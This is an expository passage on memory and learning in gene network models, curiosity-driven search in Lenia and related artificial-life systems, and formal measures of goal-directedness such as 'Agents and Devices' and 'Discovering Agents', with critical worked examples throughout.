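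A gene can raise or lower the activity of other genes through the proteins it codes for. A gene regulatory network model represents genes as nodes and gives each one a rule for how its activity depends on the others. In a Boolean model, every gene is either on or off. In a continuous model, each gene or protein has a level, and a differential equation gives its rate of change. The rules and connections stay fixed in these experiments, so the network can store a memory only in the current state of its nodes.

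### One trial with food and a bell

Pavlov's dog salivated at food but not at a bell. After food and bell had come together repeatedly, it salivated at the bell alone.

To try this on a network, an experimenter assigns three roles to its nodes. The response (the salivation) is a node whose activity the experimenter watches. The unconditioned stimulus (the food) is a node that already triggers the response, and the neutral stimulus (the bell) is one that does not. The experimenter presents a stimulus by holding its node on for a while, even if the node's rule would turn it off, and then releasing it.

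Levin and Biswas (2022), in *Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks*, a patent application, describe a small network that passes the test with the help of a memory node, *M*. These rules, with *F* for food, *B* for bell and *R* for response, produce the behaviour they describe:

*M* turns on if *F* and *B* are both on, and then stays on.

*R* is on if *F* is on, or if *B* and *M* are both on.

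The food and bell nodes are off unless the experimenter holds them on. A full trial goes like this:

| Phase | Food | Bell | Memory | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food alone | on | off | off | on |
| Bell alone | off | on | off | off |
| Food and bell together | on | on | on | on |
| Rest | off | off | on | off |
| Bell alone again | off | on | on | on |

The bell now triggers the response, although no rule has changed. Neither stimulus can turn *M* on by itself, so the new response depends on the pairing and not just on earlier stimulation. The network's learning is still much cruder than a dog's. One pairing is enough, and the memory never fades, whereas a dog usually stops salivating if the bell keeps ringing without food.

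When both stimuli are off, this network has two attractors, which differ only in whether *M* is on. Pairing the stimuli moves the network from one basin of attraction to the other. Levin and Biswas describe associative learning in a continuous model the same way.

### Memory in 35 Boolean networks

Biswas, Manicka, Hoel and Levin published a survey of such networks in 2021, which the patent application reproduces. They took all 35 networks with fewer than 25 nodes from a public database, Cell Collective, and tried different nodes in the three roles. They looked for five kinds of memory:

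| Kind of memory | Training | Sign of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the unconditioned stimulus | food alone | the response stays on after the food stops |
| Pairing | food and bell together | the response stays on after both stop |
| Transfer | food alone | the bell now triggers the response |
| Associative | food and bell together | the bell now triggers the response |
| Consolidation | food and bell together | the bell triggers the response, but only after a delay |

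Of the 35 networks, 32 showed at least one kind of memory. Memory based on the unconditioned stimulus was the most common, followed by transfer memory. The paper's text lists five networks with associative memory, but a figure legend gives only two.

The most common kind of memory is also the least demanding. Even a light switch has it, because the switch stays on after it is released. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* links this kind of memory in cells to bistability (having two stable states). Transfer memory closely resembles what animal researchers call pseudoconditioning, in which exposure to food alone makes an animal react to a bell. Because the animal has not learned to associate the two, researchers run control experiments to rule out pseudoconditioning.

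The accuracy figures in the patent application imply that 15 of the 17 networks from specialised cell types had memory in more than half of the combinations that counted, compared with only one of the other 18. This difference makes biological sense even if no learning is involved. A specialised cell has to keep its identity after the signal that produced it has gone, so its network needs a switch that stays set.

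### Levels instead of switches

In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) ran similar tests on 35 continuous models of genes, proteins and metabolites. To stimulate a node, they held it at 100 times its highest normal level or at a hundredth of its lowest. They counted a node as responding if its average level at least doubled or halved.

Biswas and colleagues found memory in all but four of the models. Thirty had memory based on the unconditioned stimulus, and 12 of these lost more than half of it over long waits. Adding noise increased the amount of memory by 20% on average, especially associative memory. They suggest that noise helps memory, as it does in some other biological systems, but it can also push more responses past a fixed threshold by chance.

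They compared these models with 500 random ten-node networks with similar numbers and patterns of connections. The biological models had more of most kinds of memory and kept more of it when the experimenters added or deleted connections. The random networks were better at holding two associative memories trained at the same time. About half of them could hold both in some combinations, compared with only two biological models. When the experimenters trained the two memories one after the other, every network lost both.

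Such strong stimulation can produce something that looks like memory in a system with no switch at all. Take a protein with two forms, *A* and *B*, which turn into each other at equal rates:

d*A*/d*t* = *B* − *A*

d*B*/d*t* = *A* − *B*

Suppose *A* and *B* both start at one unit. If an experimenter holds *A* at 100, *B* climbs towards 100 too, and both stay there after the experimenter releases *A*. *B* passes the test for memory based on the unconditioned stimulus, but only because the experimenter added protein and nothing in the equations removes it.

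One example in the study, a cycle in which a protein called MAPK gains and loses phosphate groups, may work this way. Biswas and colleagues raised the level of the form with two phosphates, and the level of the form with one phosphate kept rising after they stopped. They suggest that feedback in the cycle may explain this, and feedback can create a second stable state. But leftover protein would also keep the level rising. Checking whether the total amount of protein had changed would help distinguish the two explanations.

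This also weakens the comparison with random networks, which Biswas and colleagues built from a different kind of equation, in which every gene's level decays. Decay would remove the extra protein in the example, and therefore the apparent memory. So the biological models may have shown more memory partly because some of them conserve matter.

Researchers hope to train a patient's cells to respond to a harmless drug by pairing it with a powerful but toxic one. So far the evidence comes from simulations. *Re-training Molecular Networks*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of a $3.9 million grant to Levin that ran until March 2026, says the discovery could reshape medicine "if verified in the lab".

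### Responses that change with repetition

In habituation, the response to a repeated stimulus weakens, and in sensitisation it strengthens. Biswas and colleagues stimulated a node six times and required the response to change by a factor of at least 1.5 each time. Each effect appeared in 27 of the 35 models, for at least one choice of nodes. In the habituation example they describe, however, the stimulated node never recovered its original level, so the later stimuli were weaker. The response may have weakened for that reason rather than through habituation.

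In *Training Ecosystems*, Samanta, Hazan and Levin (2026) looked for the same effects in a model with only two equations. They call it a predator-prey model, but its equations describe two competitors, because more prey slows the predators' growth. They added prey at regular intervals and measured how long the population took to recover. Across about 220,000 combinations of settings, repetition slowed recovery in 30.0% and sped it up in 3.2%. With settings from three published ecological models, recovery became neither slower nor faster.

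A deterministic system with fixed rules responds identically to identical pulses if it starts from the same state each time. A trend across its responses therefore means that the populations had not fully returned to their earlier state when the next pulse came. Samanta and colleagues' definition counts this as memory, because past stimuli change future responses, but it also applies to a bath that is still draining when someone adds the next bucket of water.

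They also report "number learning" in 3.1% of settings, where recovery time stayed steady, then jumped by more than 3% after a particular number of pulses. This is probably a rounding effect, because the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 time units. In one example, each pulse added 1.504 prey to a population of 25, or 6%, and the population counted as recovered once it was within 5% of its earlier level. According to the equations, the first recovery takes about 0.18 time units, or two steps. If the true recovery time drifts slowly, the recorded time will stay the same for several pulses and then change by a whole step, which is far more than 3%. Noise equal to 0.5% of the population removed the jump in the case they tested. Repeating the simulation with much smaller steps would show whether the jump remains.

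### Searching every combination of nodes

A network of *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ways to assign the three roles. That makes 720 for ten nodes and 12,144 for 24, even before the experimenter chooses whether to raise or lower each stimulus. If each assignment had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a memory test, a ten-node network would have a 51% chance of at least one pass, and a 24-node network would almost certainly have one. Finding some memory in 32 of 35 networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks are special, and the share of assignments that pass is more informative.

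These hits differ from the flukes of an ordinary experiment. The models are deterministic, so a hit found without added noise will appear again every time someone runs the same simulation. The doubt is whether it matters, because the search may pick out three nodes that no cell ever uses in those roles. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* reports that the same network showed different kinds of memory depending on which nodes the observer chose, and treats this as a strength. It is one for an engineer looking for a way to control a cell, who needs only one combination that works. (Automated tools such as those in *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* search more widely still.)

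Comparing biological networks with random ones answers part of the objection. In the Boolean survey, the researchers also searched thousands of randomised versions of the biological networks. A version with the same number of nodes gives the search the same number of chances to find memory, so the size of the search can't explain why the biological networks had disproportionately more of it.

The actual explanation is less clear. Levin's group suggests that evolution favours networks with memory. But researchers also choose which networks to model, and they are often interested in processes that involve switches, such as a cell becoming one type or another. Either evolution or this selection would produce a database with many networks that have several stable states.

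For continuous models, a fairer comparison would keep the chemical equations and any conserved quantities but randomise which molecules affect which. The differences between groups of organisms also need checking. In the Boolean survey, the published figures imply that memory was common in 15 of 21 vertebrate networks and only one of the other 14, but in the continuous models, Biswas and colleagues found memory spread evenly across the groups.

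### Does training make the whole more than its parts?

Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin reported in 2025 that conditioning gene network models increases their causal emergence, a measure of how much the whole system predicts about its future beyond what its parts predict. Under one definition, given in *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, a large-scale feature is emergent if the parts determine it but it predicts the system's future better than any subset of the parts does.

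One way to test for this subtracts what the parts predict separately from what the whole predicts:

Ψ = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V* is the large-scale feature, *X* stands for each part in turn, and *I* is the information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. Suppose two genes switch on and off at random, except that they will match at the next step if they match now, and differ if they differ now. At the start, they are equally likely to match or differ. Let *V* be whether they match. The current value of *V* determines its next value, which gives one bit of information. The current state of either gene alone gives no information about the next value of *V*, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

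These two genes have no goal and have learned nothing, so a positive score is not evidence of a goal or of learning. Causal emergence is also not rare. *Consilience in Causation* found instances of it with every measure of causation tested, and more of it when the small-scale parts were noisy. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* lists three ways of quantifying it, so scores from different studies may not be comparable. The result for gene networks is interesting because the score changed with training.

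A later preprint, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, describes a way to find stimuli that erase a network's memories without altering its connections. The gains in causal emergence remained after the memories were erased, so a high score can't show that a network still remembers anything. The preprint suggests a ratchet effect, in which a network keeps the integration it gained from learning even when it forgets. A simpler possible explanation is that stimulation has a lasting effect on the score that has little to do with the learned association. Giving other copies of the network the same stimuli separately, instead of in pairs, would help to decide between these explanations.

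Studies of other learning systems also suggest caution about comparing scores only before and after training. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), the score fell and then rose as artificial networks learned, and it did the same in a model of rats' brain activity over eight training sessions, so a measurement taken too early would have shown a decline. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) found that causal emergence predicted artificial agents' final reward better than several standard measures did, but could not establish that causal emergence helped the agents learn.

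### Learning without a goal

Settling into another stable state can be a form of learning. Computer memory consists of switches with two stable states, and a gene network can use such switches in a similar way. *Stochasticity, bistability and the wisdom of crowds* describes a model that stores many associations at once. The number of associations is proportional to the square root of the number of bistable elements.

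Learning differs from a mere change of state in how specifically the change depends on experience. A light switch stays on regardless of who pressed it or why. In the four-node network, food and bell must be presented together, and afterwards only the response to the bell is different. A convincing test of a larger network would show that presenting the two stimuli separately does not produce the change, and that other neutral stimuli do not start triggering the response. Associative memory comes closest to this standard, and it was rare in the Boolean survey.

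A system can genuinely learn without having a goal in the minimal sense. A system with a goal resists disturbances, whereas memory requires some part of the system to stay changed. If an experimenter turns *M* off in the trained four-node network, *M* stays off until the next pairing because nothing in the network restores it. The response also achieves nothing, since turning *R* on brings no food and affects no other node.

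Learning would be evidence of a goal if the system used it to keep some variable steady. Suppose a cell maintains its level of a nutrient, and a chemical signal regularly comes shortly before the supply drops. If the cell came to take up extra nutrient in response to the signal alone, and its level then fell less in each shortage, it would be using learning to pursue a goal. An experimenter could check this by giving the signal and the shortage at unrelated times, which should remove the benefit. The surveys of gene networks tested whether a response changed, but not whether the change helped the network keep any variable steady.

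## Automated search for behaviours nobody specified

The surveys of gene networks looked for kinds of learning that psychologists had already named. A search program can also find behaviour that has no name yet by running a system thousands of times and steering each new run towards results unlike the earlier ones. One family of these programs is called intrinsically motivated goal exploration, or curiosity search, because it began as a model of how children explore.

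The researcher first chooses a behavioural descriptor, which is a short list of numbers that summarises what the system did in a run. The program then works like this:

1. Run the system a number of times with random settings, and store the settings and the descriptor of each run.
2. Pick a target, which is a random point in the space of possible descriptors.
3. Find the stored run that came closest to the target.
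4. Copy its settings and change them slightly.
5. Run the system with the new settings, store the result and go back to step 2.

Researchers in this field call the target a "goal", but it belongs to the search program, not to the system. If a result misses the target, the program stores it anyway and may use it as the starting point for a later target.

Choosing a target behaviour and looking for settings that produce it works better than varying the settings at random when many settings lead to much the same result. Suppose a system has one setting, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1, and its behaviour is *x*²⁰. Nine tenths of the range gives a behaviour below 0.13 and only 3.4% gives one above 0.5, so random sampling mostly finds similar behaviours. A curiosity search picks half of its targets above 0.5. If the target is 0.7 and the closest stored run used *x* = 0.96, which gives 0.44, a small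 change to 0.98 gives 0.67. The search can then start from that run when it aims for higher targets.

### Searching Lenia for different shapes

In *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019) compared random sampling with curiosity search in Lenia. Both methods varied the starting pattern and seven numbers that control the rule. Each search had 5,000 runs, and curiosity search chose the settings for its first 1,000 at random. They repeated every search ten times.

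To score variety, they took 13 measurements of each final pattern, split each measurement's range into seven parts and counted how many of the resulting boxes contained at least one pattern. There are about 97 billion boxes and only 5,000 runs, so the score is in effect the number of runs that differ noticeably from one another.

Random sampling tried the most varied settings, but the patterns it produced were less varied than those of most of the curiosity searches. The four versions of curiosity search differed in their descriptors:

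| Descriptor | Variety of final patterns |
|---|---|
| Five measurements chosen by hand, such as total mass and asymmetry | higher than random sampling |
| Numbers from a neural network trained beforehand on 558 patterns | higher still |
| Numbers from a neural network trained during the search | as high as with the network trained beforehand |
| Numbers from an untrained neural network | no better than random sampling |

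The last row shows that the loop gains nothing without a suitable descriptor. The descriptor also determined which kinds of pattern the search found. Reinke and colleagues call a pattern an "animal" if it is compact and does not spread over the whole grid. The searches with trained networks found more varied animals than the one with hand-chosen measurements, but all three found equally varied spread-out patterns. Reinke and colleagues suggest that their networks capture a pattern's outline but blur its fine detail, which suits animals because they differ mostly in outline.

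The scoring may slightly favour the trained networks, because eight of the 13 measurements came from a network of the same type as those used in the searches, and the other five were the hand-chosen ones. The result also concerns only shapes. A pattern counted as an animal if it was compact at the last two of 200 steps, and nobody disturbed it to see whether it would recover.

### Training patterns to get past obstacles

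In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025), Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues built disturbances into the search. They placed round obstacles on the Lenia grid. Inside an obstacle, an extra rule removes matter so strongly that no pattern can grow. An obstacle affects a pattern only by damaging it on contact.

The descriptor was the position of the pattern's centre of mass after 50 steps. The settings were 130 numbers in the rule and a starting pattern of 40 by 40 cells. Changing so many settings at random usually made the pattern vanish or spread everywhere, so the program relied mainly on gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every setting to bring the final pattern closer to the target.

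The targets also became harder as the search went on. The first ones lay close to the starting point, and later ones usually lay a little beyond the places that earlier patterns had reached. Every run lasted 50 steps, so a more distant target required a faster pattern. The left half of the grid was empty, but the right half contained eight obstacles, which the program placed at random for every run, so patterns had to become fast before they had to become sturdy.

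Hamon and colleagues counted a moving pattern as robust if it stayed in one piece in at least 95% of its test runs. Each of these lasted 2,000 steps and had 24 obstacles, one of them directly in the pattern's path. Ten searches produced these totals:

| Method | Runs | Moving patterns | Robust moving patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity search | about 117,000 | 486 | 261 |
| Random sampling | 117,000 | 30 | 20 |

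Nine of the ten curiosity searches found at least one robust pattern. But moving patterns from random sampling were at least as likely to be robust (67%) as those from the curiosity searches (54%). The advantage of curiosity search in this test was that it found far more moving patterns.

The successes in Hamon and colleagues' 2024 preprint were also uneven. Two of the ten searches found 183 of the 261 robust patterns, and five others found only 14 between them. Patterns from the same search are probably closely related, since the program makes new ones by altering old ones. The 261 patterns are therefore much weaker evidence than 261 independent discoveries would be.

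Hamon and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When they replaced gradient descent with random changes, most attempts produced patterns that vanished or spread everywhere. Picking targets from anywhere on the grid yielded 110 moving patterns instead of 486, because most of the targets were out of reach. Removing the obstacles made the patterns faster but much less robust, even compared with equally fast patterns from the full search.

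### Conditions the search had not included

The next tests used conditions that the patterns had not met during the search. Hamon and colleagues took the ten best patterns from each of three sources: the curiosity search, random sampling and the patterns that Chan and others had found partly by hand. "Best" meant the fastest among those that had passed the first obstacle test. These are the average shares of test runs that the patterns survived:

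| Condition | Curiosity search | Random sampling | Partly by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fixed obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pattern shrunk to 15% of its size | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Very strong noise in the starting pattern | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Strong noise in every update | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

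The ten patterns from the curiosity search coped far better with moving obstacles than the handmade ones did. They were also more than five times as fast, which may be part of the reason, since a slow pattern can't get out of the way. But speed isn't the whole explanation, because equally fast patterns from the search without obstacles did worse.

In the last row, however, where every update was very noisy, the handmade patterns survived more than half of the time and those from the curiosity search hardly ever did. Training against obstacles helped against several disturbances that the search had never included, but it didn't make the patterns sturdier in general.

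### Did the search find the goal or put it there?

The researchers specified getting past obstacles in the scoring, not in Lenia's rule. The program scored settings by how close their patterns came to targets among the obstacles, so calling the behaviour unprescribed would be misleading. Crutchfield and colleagues also specified the behaviour through scoring, using a genetic algorithm that kept the tables that classified the most rows correctly.

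A goal produced by selection is still a goal in the minimal sense, because the patterns do regain their shape after damage. But selection limits what we can conclude about Lenia. The 261 robust patterns show that some of its rules support such behaviour, but not that the behaviour is common or arises without selection. Random sampling is much better evidence for that, and it produced a robust moving pattern about once in 5,850 tries, at least in the range of settings that Hamon and colleagues sampled.

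Selection also produced something different from what the scoring measured. The program scored each pattern by its distance from a target position after 50 steps, but the moving patterns don't stop there. Nothing brings them back on course after a collision, because Lenia's rule has no preferred direction. The search program's goal was the target position, but the patterns ended up with the goal of keeping their shape, so inferring their goal from how they were trained would give the wrong answer.

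Some of the patterns' behaviour was neither in the rule nor in the scoring. Although the search had only ever put one pattern on the grid at a time, Hamon and colleagues put several copies of a pattern on the same grid and observed three things:

- Some kept their separate bodies when they met, instead of merging.
- Some pairs stayed close together, parted at an obstacle and joined up again.
- Sometimes a collision produced a third pattern, which grew into a complete copy.

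The pairs that rejoined are the most interesting, because an obstacle changed the distance between the two patterns and that distance was then restored. But the evidence consists of selected films, and Hamon and colleagues don't report how often pairs rejoined, or how often two patterns would meet again by chance on a grid of that size.

They do suggest ordinary explanations for the other two. The scoring penalised patterns that grew too large, so it may have favoured rules under which extra living cells nearby die off, including a neighbour's. After hitting a wall, a pattern grows to repair itself, and if it meets another pattern while growing, the surplus matter may split off. If these explanations are right, both unplanned behaviours are by-products of selecting for patterns that survive obstacles.

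Cool and colleagues, by contrast, left the rules of their four Lenia creatures unchanged and tested a response that nobody had selected for. The creatures' ability to keep their shape is still partly a product of selection because, as Cool and colleagues point out, looking for new creatures in Lenia amounts to looking for stable attractors.

### Mapping what a fixed network can do

A search can keep the rules fixed and vary only the starting state. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, a 2025 study by Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier, Oudeyer and Levin, did this for the equations of 30 models of genes, proteins and metabolites. The program chose the starting level of every node, from a twentieth of its lowest normal level to 20 times its highest, and the descriptor was the final levels of two chosen nodes. Each pair of nodes counted as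 a separate system, so the 30 models gave 432 systems.

Curiosity search covered more of the possible end states in 290 runs, on average, than random sampling did in 900. It helped most where many starting states led to the same end state, as with the dial. In a model of a signalling pathway involving the proteins ERK and RKIP, curiosity search found four clusters of end states, while random sampling found two. In other systems, random sampling did just as well.

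A reviewer for the journal *eLife* objected that beating random sampling is weak evidence of how much of the true set of end states the search had found. Etcheverry and colleagues tested the search on two simple models whose end states were already known, and it found them all, but nobody knows the full set for the larger models.

They also report that most of the systems can reach a surprisingly wide range of steady states. Part of this result comes from how they chose the systems, because they excluded those that showed little variety. Before the search began, they ran each pair of nodes from 50 random starting states, divided the space of end states into a 20-by-20 grid and dropped every pair whose runs ended in four squares or fewer.

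The same filter affects their comparison with random networks. None of the 300 random networks they generated passed it, so they used the most varied of those that had failed. These networks had at most four end states, so they could score no more than 0.026 on their measure of variety, while the averages for different groups of organisms ranged from 0.117 to 0.238. The fact that no random network passed is informative. But every level decays in these networks, as in the random ones that Biswas and colleagues used, and Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge that the form of the equations limits how varied the end states can be.

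Conservation of matter could explain much of the difference. In the earlier example of a protein with two forms, each form ends at half of the total. If each form can start anywhere from 0.05 to 20 units, its final level can also be anywhere in that range. A search would find a continuous range of end states, but this range reflects only how much protein the experimenter put in. Repeating the search with the total amounts held constant would show how much variety remains.

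### Can the network hold the states it reaches?

Etcheverry and colleagues call every end state a "goal state", but they also tested how well the networks held these states. They disturbed a sample of runs by adding noise to the levels, suddenly pushing the levels to new values, or placing "walls" across the route the system had taken before. They then measured sensitivity, the distance the end state moved as a fraction of the extent of the original path. Sensitivity was low on average for most systems. Some networks followed long looping paths and still finished in the same place after pushes or walls.

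It is hard to tell from a low sensitivity alone whether the network resisted the disturbance. Powers's test begins by working out how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the push. The single pushes here measured 5%, 10% or 15% of the extent of the path, so a network that did not oppose them could have a sensitivity of about 0.05 to 0.15. A sensitivity of 0.05 would mean the network had cancelled two thirds of a 15% push but none of a 5% push. Dividing the change in the end state by the size of the push would separate the two cases.

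The conserved protein again shows the difficulty, because the system can look robust even though it never removes added protein. Suppose all 100 units start in the first form, so that each form ends at 50. If an experimenter adds five units to the first form partway through, each form ends at 52.5. This moves the end state by only 5% of the length of the path, but adding more protein would keep moving it.

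The maps may be useful even where the end states are not goals. In the ERK and RKIP model, six of the ten most robust paths ended with high ERK and low RKIP, a combination that researchers associate with tumours. Etcheverry and colleagues searched for a way to move the system out of these states by varying a third molecule every ten seconds for 100 seconds. They found a sequence that moved all six end states close to a region they label healthy, and it still worked when they added noise, pushes and walls. So far this has been shown only in simulation, and they suggest testing such predictions in real cells.

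### What a descriptor hides

Every search above could build only on differences its descriptor recorded. Suppose one protein stays at a level of 5, and another starts at 5 and swings between 2 and 8 every 100 seconds. After 2,500 seconds the second has completed 25 cycles and is back at 5. A descriptor that records only the final level gives both proteins the same value, so a search that uses it would not single out the second for further exploration.

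Etcheverry and colleagues removed pairs of nodes whose levels often kept cycling, because final levels describe oscillations poorly. In a separate experiment, they searched for oscillations using an artificial network with three nodes and a descriptor that breaks each signal down into its frequencies. This time the program could change the network's equations as well as its starting state. In 5,000 runs, curiosity search found 1,167 settings with sustained oscillations and random sampling found 42. Gradient descent towards one particular oscillation found none.

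The sorting cells are a starker example. If the descriptor is the final order of the values, every completed run of a mixed row gives the same result, and the program would report only one behaviour. If the descriptor also includes the share of neighbours with the same algotype halfway through the run, the runs differ and the clustering becomes visible. But a researcher would have to suspect that algotypes mattered before including them.

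A pattern's position is an equally incomplete description of its behaviour. After 50 steps, a Lenia pattern that has travelled in a circle can have the same centre of mass as one that never moved. Hamon and colleagues' program would store both under the same descriptor.

*Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules* argues that there is no single correct kind of variety to search for, because what counts as interesting depends on the observer. One practical response is to keep the settings of every run. In a deterministic system such as Lenia, a researcher who later thinks of a better descriptor can then replay the old runs and measure them again. This can reveal behaviour that the first descriptor missed, but not behaviour in parts of the system that the first descriptor never led the search to explore.

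### Letting a vision model describe the runs

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, replaced the custom-made descriptor with a general-purpose AI model. They mainly used CLIP, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers. It learned from pictures and captions across the internet to give a picture and its caption similar lists. Kumar and colleagues published the work in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2025. Their program draws each simulation as an image and can search in three ways:

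- It can look for a simulation whose images match a written description, or a series of descriptions at different times.
- It can look for a simulation that keeps producing new images. For each image, it finds the most similar earlier one, and it prefers simulations in which this similarity is low on average.
- It can look for a varied set of simulations, in which each one is as different as possible from the one most like it.

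The second kind of search scores a run by averaging each image's highest similarity to any earlier image. In a run of three images, if the second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third has similarities of 0.5 and 0.6 to the first and second, the score is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.75. A frozen simulation scores 1. In a simulation that repeats a short cycle, every image after the first cycle contributes 1 to the average.

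The method works with any system that can be shown as images. Kumar and colleagues used it on systems including Lenia, relatives of the Game of Life, and Boids, a simulation of flocking birds. They report new kinds of flocking, new cell-like patterns in Lenia, and rules similar to the Game of Life that keep producing new patterns.

They chose such a model because its measure of similarity is often close to human judgement, which helps in finding things people would call interesting. This is a drawback for detecting goals, because a model trained on people's pictures and captions may well reproduce their habit of seeing purpose where there is none. CLIP can score a simulation as a good match for the description "a cell", but the score doesn't show that the simulation repairs itself or keeps anything steady. The written description is also a specification, so whatever the first kind of search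 finds is a result of selection.

CLIP also compares single images, which can't show how a pattern responds to damage, and none of the three searches disturbs the simulation. A researcher could add a disturbance by running each simulation twice from the same starting state and damaging the pattern in one run. The program would then look for pairs of runs whose images differ after the damage and later become similar again. It would have to discard pairs in which the pattern dies in both runs, because two empty grids match perfectly. To prevent selection from affecting the result, it would also have to hold the rule fixed and vary only the starting state and the damage.

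## Formal measures of goal-directedness

Search programs and disturbance tests can find behaviour that looks purposeful, and several groups have tried to calculate how much of that behaviour a goal explains. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system. The physical stance uses the system's construction and the laws of physics, while the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

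One measure uses a recording of the system's behaviour, another uses experiments on its surroundings, and others require full knowledge of its internal states or its rule for choosing actions. They can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same sorting cell is goal-directed.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the two stances compete to predict a recorded path. A device model lists what the system does in each situation. An agent model names a goal and works out what the system would do to reach it, allowing for some rate of mistakes. The calculation averages over many models of each kind to find how probable the path is under each, then applies Bayes' rule with equal starting odds:

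P(agent) = P(path | agents) / (P(path | agents) + P(path | devices))

A stone should be classified as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground does not explain why it falls along a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, since its rule and its goal are about equally short. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, even when it only reacts to the board, because its goal of winning is shorter to state than the huge list of numbers that makes up its mechanism.

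Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to what was directly in front of them and to their own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible rules without mistakes. The agents had one of four goals, each of which was to reach a particular balloon. A lower cost in this table means a better prediction:

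| Path | Device cost | Agent cost | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | almost 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | almost 1 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | almost 0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The costs are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so the difference of 6.85 in the second row means that the path is about 940 times as probable under the agent models.

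For random moves, the test gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. This means only that the device explanation fitted better than the alternative, and both fitted poorly. A model that picks each of the four moves with equal probability would fit better than either, with a negative log-likelihood of only 100 × ln 4, or 138.6. The result for walls is also limited, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals and so the test could not have identified it as one.

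Allowing agents more goals, or more ways of pursuing them, can also change whether a system is classified as a device or an agent. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The devices scored 64.5 (lower is better) and the agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, but agents that could change their goal scored 30.3.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

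*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of choosing if its actions affected the world differently. The paper objects that a recording shows only what a system did. A measure based on behaviour could therefore classify a rock as trying to stop water because it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Under the paper's definition, the rock is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

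Their main example is a mouse on three squares of ice. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with a probability of 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it should start choosing left. It should also start choosing left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips.

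The full method identifies what the mouse is after as well as whether it adapts:

1. Choose the variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Change how one variable depends on the others, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the mouse's way of choosing changes.
3. Disconnect the mouse's choice from its consequences. If the choice is a real decision, the mouse should stop adapting.
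4. Disconnect its position from the cheese. If the mouse no longer adapts to changes in the ice, position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues' method produces a diagram that marks some variables as decisions and others as goals. They prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that any agents present choose optimally in every situation.

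A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process of an AI system as an agent, but generally not a trained policy that no longer learns. By this reasoning, the genetic algorithm that produced the density-classifying automata would adapt to a change in the task, but a finished rule table would not.

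### Reading states as beliefs

An experimenter who knows a system's complete inner workings can ask whether its states could stand for beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, describe a machine by its states, its inputs and a rule for how inputs change the state. An interpretation assigns every state a belief, meaning probabilities for some hidden fact about the world, and includes a model of how the world produces the inputs. The interpretation is consistent if every input moves the machine to a state whose belief is the one Bayes' rule requires.

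One of their examples is a system that stores only the difference between the counts of two kinds of input. If it adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails, we can read it as working out whether a coin lands heads two thirds of the time or one third. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds and each tail halves them, so a count of *n* stands for odds of 2ⁿ to 1. At a count of 3 the odds are 8 to 1. Another head makes them 16 to 1, which is what a count of 4 stands for.

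The same counter can just as consistently be interpreted as comparing a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time with one that lands heads one quarter of the time, with odds of 3ⁿ to 1. The interpretation remains consistent even if the counter is actually counting people going in and out through a turnstile, although the beliefs it attributes to the counter are then false. Virgo and colleagues accept both consequences, since they require the beliefs to be consistent but not true.

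The test rules out some interpretations. For example, if a machine has finitely many states and noise can move it from any state to any other, whatever the input, then all its states must represent the same updated belief. The machine therefore has only trivial interpretations.

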